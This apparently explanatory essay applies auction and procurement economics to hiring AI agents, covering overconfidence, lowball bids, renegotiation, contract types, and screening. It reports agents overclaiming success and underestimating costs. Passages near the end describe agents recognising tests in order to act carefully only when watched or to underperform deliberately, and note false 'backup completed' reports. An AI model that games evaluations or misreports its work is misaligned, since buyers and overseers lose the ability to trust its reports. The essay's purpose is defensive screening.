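Overclaiming can win work even when agents are accurate on average. Suppose a job would cost any bidder $100, but nobody knows this. Each agent makes an honest estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 and $120, and bids that amount. The lowest of n estimates averages

80 + 40 ÷ (n + 1) dollars.

The winning bid averages about $93 with two bidders and about $84 with ten, so with ten bidders the winner loses about $16 on a typical job. The winner may then cut corners or ask for more money, like an agent that bid low on purpose.

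Economists call this the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971 to explain why oil companies earned poor returns on drilling rights they had won at auction. The company that most overestimated the oil tended to bid the highest.

Stated success probabilities have the same problem. Suppose ten agents each succeed 70% of the time, and each one's honest estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 90%. The highest of the ten estimates will average 86%. If the shop hires the most confident agent, it should expect to overestimate that agent's chance of success by 16 percentage points, even though every estimate was honest.

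The models in MarketBench underestimated their success rate as a group, predicting 72.7% on average and passing 79.0% of tasks. But the one overconfident model won the most auctions. Buyers therefore can't trust the winning agent's claim just because agents' claims are reliable on average.

Bidders can protect themselves by adding a margin to their bids. In the $100 example, each should add about $7 when there are two bidders and $16 when there are ten, even though more competition usually means lower bids. An agent that adds no margin will undercut those that do. The shop can make its own correction by discounting the most optimistic claim more heavily when many agents have bid.

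The calculation assumes that the agents have the same true cost and make independent errors. If their costs differ, a low bid may come from a more efficient agent. If all ten agents run on the same model, their estimates may be nearly identical, so picking the lowest makes little difference, but they may all share the same error.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to predict success on 100 programming tasks before any work began. All three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A buyer who assumes bidders are right because they agree could be badly misled.

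### Harder tasks make agents look more overconfident

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks than SWE-bench Lite. Two of the models also appear in MarketBench, and the third is a coding version of GPT-5.2. Before giving a forecast, the models could read the project's code but not run or change it.

| Model | Stated, MarketBench | Actual, MarketBench | Stated, harder tasks | Actual, harder tasks |
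|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 / GPT-5.2-Codex | 63.2% | 80.6% | 70% | 35% |

Opus's success rate was 54 points lower on the harder tasks, but its forecast was only 12 points lower. The other two forecasts were higher. The studies used different prompts and tools, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the models adjusted their forecasts far too little for difficulty. GPT-5.2's forecasts looked modest in MarketBench partly because the tasks were easy for it.

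Asking for the forecast after the work didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches a 73% chance of success on average, and all three models were slightly worse at telling good patches from bad ones than before the work, though the differences could be chance. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction worked much better, cutting the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 points to 1. But such a correction mostly fixes how high the forecasts are overall, so the buyer still has a model that can barely tell its good patches from its bad ones.

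### Whether agents turn down work they can't do

A bidder also has to act on its forecast. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

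The models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted, and some learned from them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back until it accepted about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and roughly broke even. Every model was still overconfident by the ninth contract. Those that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and they got only slightly better at picking the right ones.

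The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. They took bad contracts because they expected to succeed. A larger penalty might make such an agent more cautious, but it won't help the agent tell which contracts to refuse. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in this experiment so that models couldn't solve the task before forecasting. An agent that can think first might do better.

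*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results. Models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, read 490 math problems and chose whether to solve or delegate each one. Every model kept more problems than it could solve, and some kept nearly all of them. An agent that behaved like these last models in an open market would bid on almost every task.

### Newer models

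Progress since then has been uneven. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked for their confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on a set of customer service tasks, but on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, it didn't improve and got worse for some of the latest models.

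The most recent evidence comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on sample cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast that score. All 14 models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges meant to contain the score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55% of the time.

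The agents checked their work, but mostly against cases like the ones they had been given. In about half the runs, the agent named the risk that its work would fail on other kinds of cases, and these forecasts were just as inflated as those in the other runs. An agent that lists the risks of a job may sound careful without having lowered its estimate.

The models made these forecasts after doing the work, so the results are more relevant to an agent's claim to have finished than to its bid. The researchers also chose tasks that leading models found hard, which tends to make overconfidence look worse. The models were better at comparing their own attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight achieved 41% of the improvement that always picking the best one would have.

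*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents systematically underestimated their token use before starting, as the MarketBench models did. But *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that newer agents usually overestimated how long a job would take. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. An agent that doubts it can meet the shop's Friday deadline may still have budgeted too little money for the job.

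Training can improve self-knowledge, at least in small models. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for forecasts that matched the outcome, using the Brier score or variants. In a simulated household, the agent's average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not drop. The agent mainly learned to recognise tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

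However, an operator may have little reason to pay for this kind of training. If buyers believe the probabilities that agents state, a better-calibrated agent would lose jobs to overconfident competitors.

### How quickly an ability claim goes out of date

An accurate figure for agents' ability may not stay accurate for long. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

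A success rate from late 2025 could therefore badly understate what an upgraded agent can do now. A useful claim names the model version as well as the date, because Anthropic's table gives only about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An agent's record of its own past work should include both too. If the operator upgrades the model but keeps the old record, the agent may bid too cautiously and lose jobs it could do well.

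### Measuring calibration on your own tasks

A buyer with many similar jobs, or a platform acting for many buyers, can measure calibration directly:

1. Collect past jobs that resemble the coming ones in size and difficulty. For the shop's kind of job, these might be copies of old databases with the customer details replaced. Write down what counts as success before running anything.
2. Ask the agent for a success probability and a cost before it starts each job. Describe the tools, budget and deadline it will really have, and keep the wording the same throughout. Record the model version and the date.
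3. Let the agent do every job, including those it would rather decline. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether it declines the right ones.
4. Grade the results on checks that the agent hasn't seen. In Cole and colleagues' study, about one software attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden ones.
5. Look through the failures by hand. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of 50 customer service tasks because the others contained errors, and the agents looked better calibrated on the corrected set. A wrong answer key can make an accurate agent look overconfident.
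6. Group the forecasts into bands and compare each band with its actual success rate. Then calculate the Brier score and compare it with the score from always stating the average.

Suppose an agent does 100 trial migrations, with these invented results:

| Stated success | Jobs | Successes | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| 70% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| All jobs (average 82%) | 100 | 61 | 61% |

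The agent overstates its chance of success by 21 percentage points on average. Its raw forecasts have a Brier score of 0.282, which is worse than the 0.238 it would get by stating its average success rate, 61%, every time. The buyer can correct the forecasts by reading "90%" as 65% and "70%" as 55%. That brings the score to 0.236, barely better than using the average.

The correction removes the overclaim, but it also shows that the agent's confidence carries little information. With samples this small, the 10-point difference between the bands could easily be chance. The overall success rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, which would rise to about 21 points with only 20 jobs. The buyer should test the correction on fresh jobs before relying on it, and measure again when the operator changes the model or the work gets harder.

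## Finding out why a bid is very low

Suppose the shop receives bids of $72, $70 and $40 for moving its 40,000 records. The $40 bid could be a bargain, or it could end with a half-moved database and a request for more money. The shop can't tell which from the price alone, because at least five kinds of bidder might offer it.

| Why the bid is $40 | What the shop might find |
|---|---|
| The agent really can do the job for less | Logs of similar jobs show low token use, and the final prices match the bids |
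| The operator made an honest mistake | The estimate rests on small, tidy databases, and past estimates missed in both directions |
| The operator has little to lose | The company is new, owns almost nothing, and bids lowest on jobs whose cost is hardest to predict |
| The operator plans to reopen the price | Past jobs ended well above the bid, and the operator won't price likely extras in advance |
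| The operator plans to deliver less than it promised | $40 wouldn't pay for the promised steps at public model prices, and logs of past jobs show no backups |

The shop can easily catch some honest mistakes by telling all three bidders that the database contains about 3,000 duplicate records and letting them revise their bids or withdraw. An operator that had overlooked the duplicates will probably raise its price. An operator that keeps its bid at $40 may be efficient, or it may have no intention of doing the job at that price.

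The explanations can also overlap. For instance, an operator with no assets may plan to ask for more money on Thursday and disappear if the shop refuses.

Economists have studied two of the five in detail: the bidder with little to lose and the bidder who plans to reopen the price. Their research covered builders, road pavers and telephone companies, so applying the results to AI agents involves some guesswork.

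### Bidders with little to lose

In *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003) explain why a firm close to bankruptcy can underbid a healthy firm with the same costs.

In their model, every firm expects the job to cost the same amount, say $100. The actual cost is equally likely to be $80 or $120, and the winner learns which only after starting. Firms differ only in their assets, which the buyer can't see. Limited liability lets a firm close down if its losses exceed its assets.

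In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder gets the job, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. A firm does best by bidding the lowest price it would accept, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid.

A firm with at least $20 can cover its loss in the bad outcome. At a price of P dollars, its profit is either P − 80 or P − 120 dollars, which averages P − 100, so it bids $100.

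Now take a firm with assets of $4. If the cost turns out to be $120, the firm closes and ends up with nothing. If the cost is $80, it ends up with 4 + P − 80. It will accept any price at which the average of these two outcomes is at least the $4 it already has. The lowest such price solves

½ × (4 + P − 80) = 4,

which gives P = 84. At that price, the firm has an even chance of doubling its $4 or losing it. A firm with no assets at all would bid $80, which is the cost if everything goes well.

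The general formula for a firm that can't absorb the bad outcome is

bid = c − k + A × q ÷ (1 − q),

where c is the expected cost, k is the saving if things go well, A is the firm's assets and q is the chance that things go badly. The poorer the firm, the lower the bid. Unlike a victim of the winner's curse, this firm hasn't misjudged anything. It bids low because someone else will bear most of its losses.

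When a firm can't cover its losses, the buyer has to. Suppose a firm from which the buyer could recover only $4 beats a solvent one. Half the time, the firm finishes the job and the buyer pays $100, the second-lowest bid. The other half, the firm closes and the buyer bears the full $120 cost of the job, less the $4. That averages $108, before delay and legal fees. If those come to $40 per failure, the buyer can expect to spend $128 on a job that the solvent firm would have done for $100.

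Hiring the firm wouldn't be a bargain even if the buyer paid only the $84 bid. The buyer would spend either $84 or $116, which averages $100, and would still face the cost of failure.

### More bidders, and cheaper ones to create

In this model an insolvent firm wins whenever at least one takes part. ("Insolvent" here means any firm that the bad outcome would bankrupt.) If a share s of all firms is insolvent, the chance that at least one of N bidders is insolvent is

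1 − (1 − s)^N.

With s at 30%, the chance of a risky winner is 51% with two bidders and 97% with ten. Inviting more bids, the usual advice to buyers, therefore makes a risky winner almost certain.

Calveras and colleagues warn against concluding that competition is harmful. They assume that all firms have equal costs, which leaves out the main benefit of inviting more bidders, the chance of finding a more efficient one. In the example, a solvent firm that could do the job for $75 would beat every insolvent rival, because none of them would bid below $80. A buyer who invites ten bids instead of two therefore has good reason to check the winner's finances more closely, but not necessarily to invite fewer bids.

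The share of insolvent bidders could easily be higher than 30% in an open agent market. Firms in the model can't choose their assets, but an operator with plenty of money could put each agent in a separate company and leave only $4 in it. If 70% of bidders were set up this way, even a two-bidder auction would include at least one of them 91% of the time.

Construction has a milder version of the same problem. Calveras and colleagues note that building firms are easy to close and reopen because they can subcontract everything. More than 80,000 American contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects and over $21 billion in liabilities. An agent's operator may own even less than a builder, since it can rent both the model and the computers, and it may be able to abandon its listing without going through bankruptcy.

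The danger also depends on how uncertain the cost is. If the job costs either $98 or $102, no firm bids below $98 and there is little to gamble on. The same is true of a standardised call that costs a fraction of a cent. A long job on a messy database gives a bidder much more to gamble on, especially as agents tend to underestimate their token use.

Rejecting unusually low bids doesn't reliably solve the problem. Several European countries have excluded bids that fall more than, say, 10% or 15% below the average. Calveras and colleagues doubt that this keeps out insolvent firms, because those firms can raise their bids to look solvent.

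Research by Pagnozzi and Saral also supports the basic mechanism. In *Auctions with Limited Liability through Default or Resale*, they combine theory with an experiment on bidders unsure what the item is worth to them, and conclude that limited liability may lead to more aggressive bidding and an inefficient choice of winner.

The payment rule may matter too. Calveras and colleagues get the same expected result whether the buyer pays the winner's own bid or the second-lowest one. In *Bidding into the Red*, Board (2007) studied auctions in which the bidders are buying, and found more bankruptcies when the winner pays the second-highest bid than when it pays its own. If bankruptcy is very costly, the seller should prefer the winner to pay its own bid. The two models make different assumptions, so a platform shouldn't treat either payment rule as safe without testing it.

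### The 1996 C-block auction

In 1996 the US government auctioned the C block, a block of radio spectrum for mobile phone services, to small businesses only. The bidders were buying, so an aggressive bid was a high one. According to the FCC, the US communications regulator, 90 bidders won 493 licences, counting a quick reauction that July. The winners could pay 90% of the price over ten years.

The winners of the auction, which closed in May 1996, had promised to pay about $10 billion. According to Calveras and colleagues, nobody set proper credit requirements, and many firms overbid because they were counting on renegotiation or bankruptcy. By March 1997, several winners had asked to change their payment terms, and the regulator suspended everyone's instalments (FCC, 1997).

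The government was now in a weak position. The Congressional Budget Office's *Impending Defaults by Winning Bidders in the FCC's C Block Auction* (1997) compared keeping the original terms, renegotiating them and taking the licences back. The FCC eventually let each winner choose among several forms of relief, including an amnesty.

Musick (2005), in *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services*, measured the damage by the amount of spectrum available and the number of people it could reach. Winners returned licences that accounted for a third of the C block's potential coverage, and bankrupt winners, most prominently NextWave, fought in court to keep many others. Spectrum in some areas lay unused for almost a decade, while all the spectrum in two other blocks, where small businesses got no special treatment, was available within months.

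When the regulator reauctioned returned licences in 1999, it dropped instalment payments, and none of the small businesses that won with special treatment failed to meet their obligations. That fits the theory, but the regulator also offered smaller licences that year, which were easier to afford, and Musick thinks this probably helped.

The failed winners kept what they had won, and the shop could face a similar problem. An operator that runs out of money may still have the only complete copy of the shop's half-converted records. If the shop keeps the original database and the partial work in its own account, it can at least hire someone else.

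### Bidding low to reopen the price

A bidder can also afford a low price if it expects to make money from changes later. Arozamena, Ganuza and Weinschelbaum (2025), in *Corruption and Renegotiation in Procurement*, model bidding for an incomplete contract. Each firm takes possible renegotiation into account when it bids, so

bid = cost − (chance of renegotiation × profit from renegotiation).

Profit here means whatever the firm can charge beyond the cost of the extra work. Suppose there is an even chance that the price reopens, and one bidder is much better at exploiting it:

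| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original job | $100 | $110 |
| Profit if the price reopens | $40 | $70 |
| Average profit from reopening | $20 | $35 |
| Bid | $80 | $75 |
| Bid plus average profit from reopening | $100 | $110 |

Bidder B wins with the lower bid, although it costs more to run. If the buyer pays what B bid, it should expect to spend $110 in total, compared with $100 with A. Arozamena and colleagues use a second-price auction, in which B would be paid A's bid of $80, for an expected total of $115. Neither total for B includes the cost of the extra work itself, which the buyer would also have to pay.

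Low bids of this kind become harmful when some bidders can extract more than others. If B, like A, could extract only $40, it would bid $90 and lose to A's $80. The buyer would then expect to spend $100 in total, because competition would have forced A to lower its bid by the profit it expected from renegotiating.

A more complete contract reduces that advantage. If the chance of reopening the price falls from 50% to 20%, A bids $92 and B bids $96, so A, the cheaper firm, wins again. With these figures, A wins whenever the chance is below one in three.

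In the 2025 model, the advantage comes from one firm bribing the official who handles renegotiation, who then lets it keep the whole gain. Arozamena and colleagues connect this to Odebrecht, a construction company that bribed about 600 politicians and officials in ten Latin American countries. They cite earlier research that found Odebrecht earned more revenue from renegotiation on projects with evidence of corruption.

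An AI agent might get a similar advantage without bribery if the buyer's own agent handles requests for changes and is as easy to manipulate as some agents in the Magentic Marketplace simulation. An operator that knows how to get such an agent to approve its requests can afford to bid less than a more efficient competitor.

Arozamena and colleagues also find that the advantage matters more when firms have similar costs, because a small difference then decides the winner. Similar costs may be common among agents, since many operators can rent the same models at the same prices. If only one bidder has special bargaining power, more competition helps, unlike in the Wild Bids model, because adding ordinary rivals makes it more likely that one of them is cheap enough to win anyway.

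### How common and costly renegotiation is

Governments and firms routinely renegotiate some kinds of public contract. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, examined nearly 1,000 Latin American concessions, which are contracts for a private firm to run something like a toll road or water system. According to *Renegotiations* (2014), a book chapter on such contracts, 54.4% of the transport concessions and 74.4% of the water concessions had been renegotiated. In Chile, governments and firms renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions that the public works ministry awarded between 1992 and 2005. In Mexico, renegotiating highway contracts from the late 1980s cost taxpayers more than $8 billion.

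These figures don't show how many of the winners had planned it. Concessions can last for decades, and demand, laws and governments change in that time. A database job due Friday leaves much less time for surprises, so the percentages themselves probably don't apply to jobs like that.

PPIAF's *Contract Renegotiation and Adaptation*, part of a guide for governments, draws more useful advice from this experience. It suggests that turning down unjustified requests to renegotiate discourages aggressive bids in future. Renegotiation should happen only when it is justified by events that the contract provides for or by major unexpected ones. The shop may find this hard to follow on a Thursday night, but a platform that handles thousands of jobs can more easily set a rule and stick to it.

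Changing a contract also has costs that don't turn into anyone's profit. These "adaptation costs" might include disputes, disrupted schedules and time spent haggling. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimated them at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid for highway paving contracts, much more than the bidders' markups. On a $70 job, that would be about $5 to $10.

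According to the study, firms bid lower when they expect to profit from renegotiation and higher when they expect adaptation costs, because they charge for the arguments and delays they foresee. A vague task description can therefore attract some bids that are too low and others that are higher than necessary, which makes lowball bids harder to identify. An honest operator may bid $80 for the shop's job because it read the description carefully and noticed what's missing.

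### When a higher final price is fine

An overrun, meaning a final price above the agreed one, doesn't prove that anyone behaved badly. The shop may decide on Wednesday that it wants the duplicates merged after all. If it pays another $50 for work worth $200 to it, it is better off than if it had refused to change the contract.

A buyer may even choose a plan that makes overruns likely. *Renegotiation and Discrimination in Symmetric Procurement Auctions* (Arozamena, Ganuza and Weinschelbaum, 2021) summarises a model that Ganuza published in 2007, in which suppliers specialise in different designs and the buyer deliberately spends less on working out the best design before the auction. This makes suppliers compete harder, so the buyer saves more on the initial price than it expects to lose on later changes. *Optimal Cost Overruns* (Herweg and Schwarz, 2018) also treats overruns in procurement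 auctions as potentially optimal.

For the shop, this is a reason not to try to describe every possible problem before asking for bids. On a $70 job, an hour of the owner's time spent writing the description could easily cost more than the overrun it prevents. When a bill does go up, the owner should first check whether the extra money pays for something new or for work that the original price was supposed to cover.

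### The American rule on "buying-in"

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* describes buying-in as making an offer below anticipated costs while expecting to recover the loss later. The supplier may expect to raise the contract amount after the award, for example through unnecessary or overpriced changes, or to win follow-on contracts at inflated prices.

*FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten version of the regulation, requires the official in charge to make sure that suppliers don't recover these losses through the price of changes or certain follow-on contracts. The official should also get a price commitment for as much of the programme as is practical, for example by asking for a single price covering several years or for "priced options", which fix the price of additional quantities before the award.

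This approach helps buyers who can't tell why a bid is low, because the official doesn't have to prove what the supplier intended. If the supplier can't recover its loss later, buying-in stops being profitable, but an efficient supplier can still win with a low price.

The shop can copy the idea of priced options by asking each agent to include in its bid a price for sorting out duplicates. Suppose the $40 agent would charge $50 for this and the $70 agent would charge $10. The first agent is $30 cheaper if there are no duplicates and $10 more expensive if there are, at $90 against $80. If both do equally good work, the $40 agent is the better deal unless the chance of duplicates is more than 75%.

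Priced options work only for problems the shop can foresee, and follow-on work is harder to price. An agent that builds the new database in a format only it understands may be the only one that can maintain it cheaply. The shop could ask each bidder to include a price for a year's maintenance, or require a standard format that other agents can work with.

Bidding low to win a first few reviews resembles the second kind of buying-in, because the operator expects to recover the loss from later customers. The first customer may get a real bargain if the operator can afford the loss and has a reason to do the job well.

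### When an agent asks for more halfway through

An agent that wants to reopen the deal may ask for more money, tokens, time or permissions. If the shop pays for the tokens, using more of them raises the price. Extra time can harm the shop more than a higher price would if it makes the shop miss its deadline.

Permissions are different because granting one may expose the buyer to losses that don't appear on any bill. Suppose the agent bid on the understanding that it would rehearse on a copy of the database, and then asks for permission to change the live one. Skipping the rehearsal saves the operator money but exposes the shop to a much larger loss. Such a request can be legitimate, but the shop should treat it like a request for more money and ask what it gets in return. A buying agent that automatically approves requests within a spending limit would miss the added risk.

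How much an agent can demand depends on what it would cost to replace it. Suppose the agent stops on Thursday with half the records moved and asks for more money to sort out duplicates. The extra work would cost its operator $30. If a replacement has to start again, the shop will pay $70 more than it still owes the first agent and lose another $60 by missing the Friday deadline. The shop is better off agreeing to anything up to $130, and at that price the operator would make a $100 profit on the extra work.

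Now suppose the first agent has saved its work in a form that others can use. A replacement can continue from there and finish on time for $35 more than the shop still owes. The first agent can then charge at most $35 for the extra work, which leaves a profit of $5.

This also affects the original bids. An operator with a cost of $70 and an even chance of reaching a moment like this one can bid $20 and still break even if replacing its agent means starting again. If a replacement can use the saved work, the operator has to bid at least $67.50. These are extreme cases because they assume that the operator can make the shop pay the most it would accept, but they show how much lower an operator can bid when it expects the buyer to have no alternative.

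An agent should be easier to replace than a builder, because another agent may be available within minutes and a folder of partial work is quick to copy. But this holds only if the shop has the partial work and can understand it without the first agent's plan or memory, which Agent2Agent doesn't share. An agent can also leave a live database half converted, with its notes on what it changed stored on the operator's computers.

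The shop can deal with much of this in the task description. It can require the agent to:

- save its work to the shop's account after every 5,000 records
- keep a list of completed steps and known problems there
- leave the old database usable until the shop accepts the new one
- use access credentials that the shop can cancel.

The agent's notes need checking, because a replacement agent that relies on a false "backup completed" could make things worse. Meeting the requirements also costs money, which might raise an honest bid by a few dollars. A second agent won't help if neither can do the job, which is quite possible if both run on the same model.

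### Fixed, capped and cost-plus prices

The kind of contract determines who pays the extra cost when a job is harder than expected. Under a fixed-price contract, the operator does. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the operator's actual costs plus a fee. A capped contract works like cost-plus up to a limit, and the operator pays anything beyond it.

The table shows three contracts for the earlier job, which is equally likely to cost $80 or $120. Each contract is set so that a solvent operator breaks even on average, so the cost-plus fee is zero. A real operator would want some profit under all three.

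| Contract | Shop pays if cost is $80 | Shop pays if cost is $120 | Operator's loss if cost is $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $100 | $100 | $100 | $20 |
| Cost plus $5, capped at $115 | $85 | $115 | $5 |
| Cost plus a fee of $0 | $80 | $120 | $0 |

The shop pays $100 on average under each contract, as long as the operator finishes the job. But the fixed price works only if the operator can absorb a $20 loss. An operator with $4 in assets falls $16 short under the fixed price and $1 short under the cap, and has no shortfall under cost-plus. Reducing the operator's risk therefore removes most of the advantage a poor operator has in the bidding.

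Under cost-plus, the operator gains nothing by saving tokens. According to Arozamena and colleagues' summary of Bajari and Tadelis (2001), fixed prices give suppliers more reason to reduce costs, while sharing costs makes later changes less expensive to agree. A fixed price suits a job that the buyer can describe well and doesn't expect to change. Cost-plus becomes more attractive when changes are likely and disputes over each one would be expensive.

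Cost-plus can also make overclaiming easier. If the shop gives the job to the agent with the lowest cost estimate and then pays whatever the job costs, the operator can estimate $40, spend $120 and lose nothing. Capping payment slightly above each bidder's own estimate makes a low estimate risky again. But the operator must be able to afford any costs above the cap, or the agent will stop when it reaches the limit.

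Any contract based on costs also needs a trustworthy bill. The operator normally reports its own token use, which it could inflate. The shop could instead open an account with the model company, set a spending limit and let the agent use the account. The shop would then see the real charges and which model the agent was calling. It still wouldn't know whether the agent needed all those tokens, but it could compare spending with the number of records moved and stop the job if spending grew out of proportion.

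Many jobs need a mixture of pricing arrangements. For the database move, the shop could agree a fixed price for the 40,000 records it knows about and an option price for duplicates. A small capped budget could cover unforeseen work, with the shop's owner approving any request for more money or wider access.

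## Testing agents and bids before the award

A buyer that can't rely on an agent's claims can test the agent, question its bid, or do both before awarding the job. Economists call this screening.

The simplest way for a buyer to test an agent is to post a task whose answer the buyer already knows, without hinting that it is a test. Mittal calls such a task a challenge. The shop could post last year's database move as an ordinary job, with invented customer details, and compare the agent's work with the shop's finished database.

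### What ten test tasks can show

Suppose 30% of the agents that apply are careful ones that succeed 90% of the time, and the rest are cheap ones that succeed 55% of the time. An agent with success probability p gets exactly k out of n tasks right with probability

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of n. Adding up the results for eight, nine and ten successes gives the chance of passing a ten-task test with a pass mark of eight. The table compares this test with some others.

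| Test | Careful agent passes | Cheap agent passes | Careful share of agents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 90% | 55% | 41% |
| 10 tasks, pass mark 7 | 99% | 27% | 61% |
| 10 tasks, pass mark 8 | 93% | 10% | 80% |
| 10 tasks, pass mark 9 | 74% | 2% | 93% |
| 20 tasks, pass mark 16 | 96% | 2% | 96% |

Testing agents on a single task barely raises the share of careful agents among those that pass, while a ten-task test with a pass mark of eight raises it from 30% to 80%. A pass mark of nine keeps out more cheap agents but also turns away a quarter of the careful ones. A longer test keeps out more cheap agents and turns away fewer careful ones, but it costs twice as much.

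The test tasks have to be about as hard as the real job. Nearly every agent would pass an easy test, including agents that fail most harder tasks.

### Retries and the cost of an attempt

An operator whose agent fails can list it again under a new name. A cheap agent needs about ten attempts on average to pass. If every operator tries up to three times, the share of passing agents that are careful falls from 80% to 61%. If all operators keep trying until their agents pass, it falls back to 30%.

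Whether retrying pays depends on what an attempt costs. If operators pay their own running costs during the test, a ten-task attempt costs the careful operator $200 and the cheap one $50. On average, the careful operator spends about $215 to pass and the cheap one about $500. But at the $25 flat fee from the earlier example, the careful operator makes a profit of $5 per job and the cheap one $20. With these figures, the cheap operator recovers its spending after about 25 jobs and the careful one after 43, so the test is a better investment for the operator it is meant to screen out.

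A fee for each attempt changes this, because the cheap operator pays it about ten times. With a $200 fee, the cheap operator expects to spend about $2,500 and the careful one about $430. If a pass is valid for 100 jobs, the careful operator earns $500 from them and makes a small profit, while the cheap one earns $2,000, which is less than it spent. At 200 jobs, the cheap operator is profitable again. So passes need to expire even if agents never change, and the fee has to rise with the amount of work a pass allows.

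A $200 fee might put off an honest newcomer, so the platform could refund it to agents that pass. The refund would reduce the careful operator's expected spending to about $230 and leave the cheap operator's at about $2,300.

Retries also let operators learn the test tasks. Suppose the platform draws ten tasks at random from a pool of 100 for each attempt. After ten attempts, an operator has seen about 65 of them. If it has worked out the answers to those, an agent that succeeds on 55% of unseen tasks will pass the next test about 80% of the time. The platform therefore has to keep writing new tasks, which is probably the largest cost of running a test for long.

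### When an agent recognises the test

A test should show how an agent behaves on ordinary work, which is harder if the agent can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each of the three closed model families did best, so current models may do better still.

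Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether recognising one changes their behaviour. The models also read finished transcripts, while an agent deciding how to approach a job has seen only the beginning.

Recognising a test doesn't help an agent that can't do the task. It matters more when the buyer is testing how careful an agent is, because the agent could make a backup during tests and skip it otherwise. An agent that recognises a test could also deliberately do worse than it can, although a seller looking for work has little reason to want that.

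The operator may spot a test more easily than the model does. A new account that posts ten similar databases full of invented names in one afternoon looks like a tester's. A platform can make tests harder to spot by building them from past jobs and posting them among real ones, from accounts that also buy real work. It can keep testing the agent this way after the agent has passed.

### When a different model does the work

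An operator could take the test with an expensive model and do the paid work with a cheap one. To do this consistently, it has to know which jobs are tests, so disguising tests as ordinary jobs helps here too. But the operator can also switch models after passing, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on auditing model providers, notes that a provider may serve the wrong model unintentionally.

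*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect a switched model using only the text of its replies. The auditor sends 200 requests and runs the claimed model on its own computer to measure how unlikely that model would be to write each reply. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the replies somewhat more or less likely, so the method first adjusts for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still look very unlikely and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would produce.

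The test wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped the model on one request in ten, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. The requests cost less than 16 cents per audit. However, the test rarely detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model, when it came from the developer's own platform and the auditor used ordinary user settings. The test never flagged this substitute when it answered one request in ten, and flagged it 7% of the time when it answered one in four.

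*API-TAIL* needs a copy of the claimed model, so it can't test closed models such as Claude and GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests those by comparing a seller's replies with fingerprints taken from reference services. Both methods suit someone who buys a model's replies directly. The shop receives a finished database that the agent made using hidden instructions and several tools, so the shop has much less to compare. Letting the agent call the model through the shop's own account would be simpler.

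Putting an expiry date on test results limits the harm when an operator changes its agent after the test and nobody detects it. In Mittal's design, an agent's description includes its version and an end date, such as 30 days after the test. A new version cancels the old evidence and triggers a new test. This catches an operator that announces its upgrades, but one that quietly switches versions the day after passing can use the old result for almost a month.

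### Who certifies the agent

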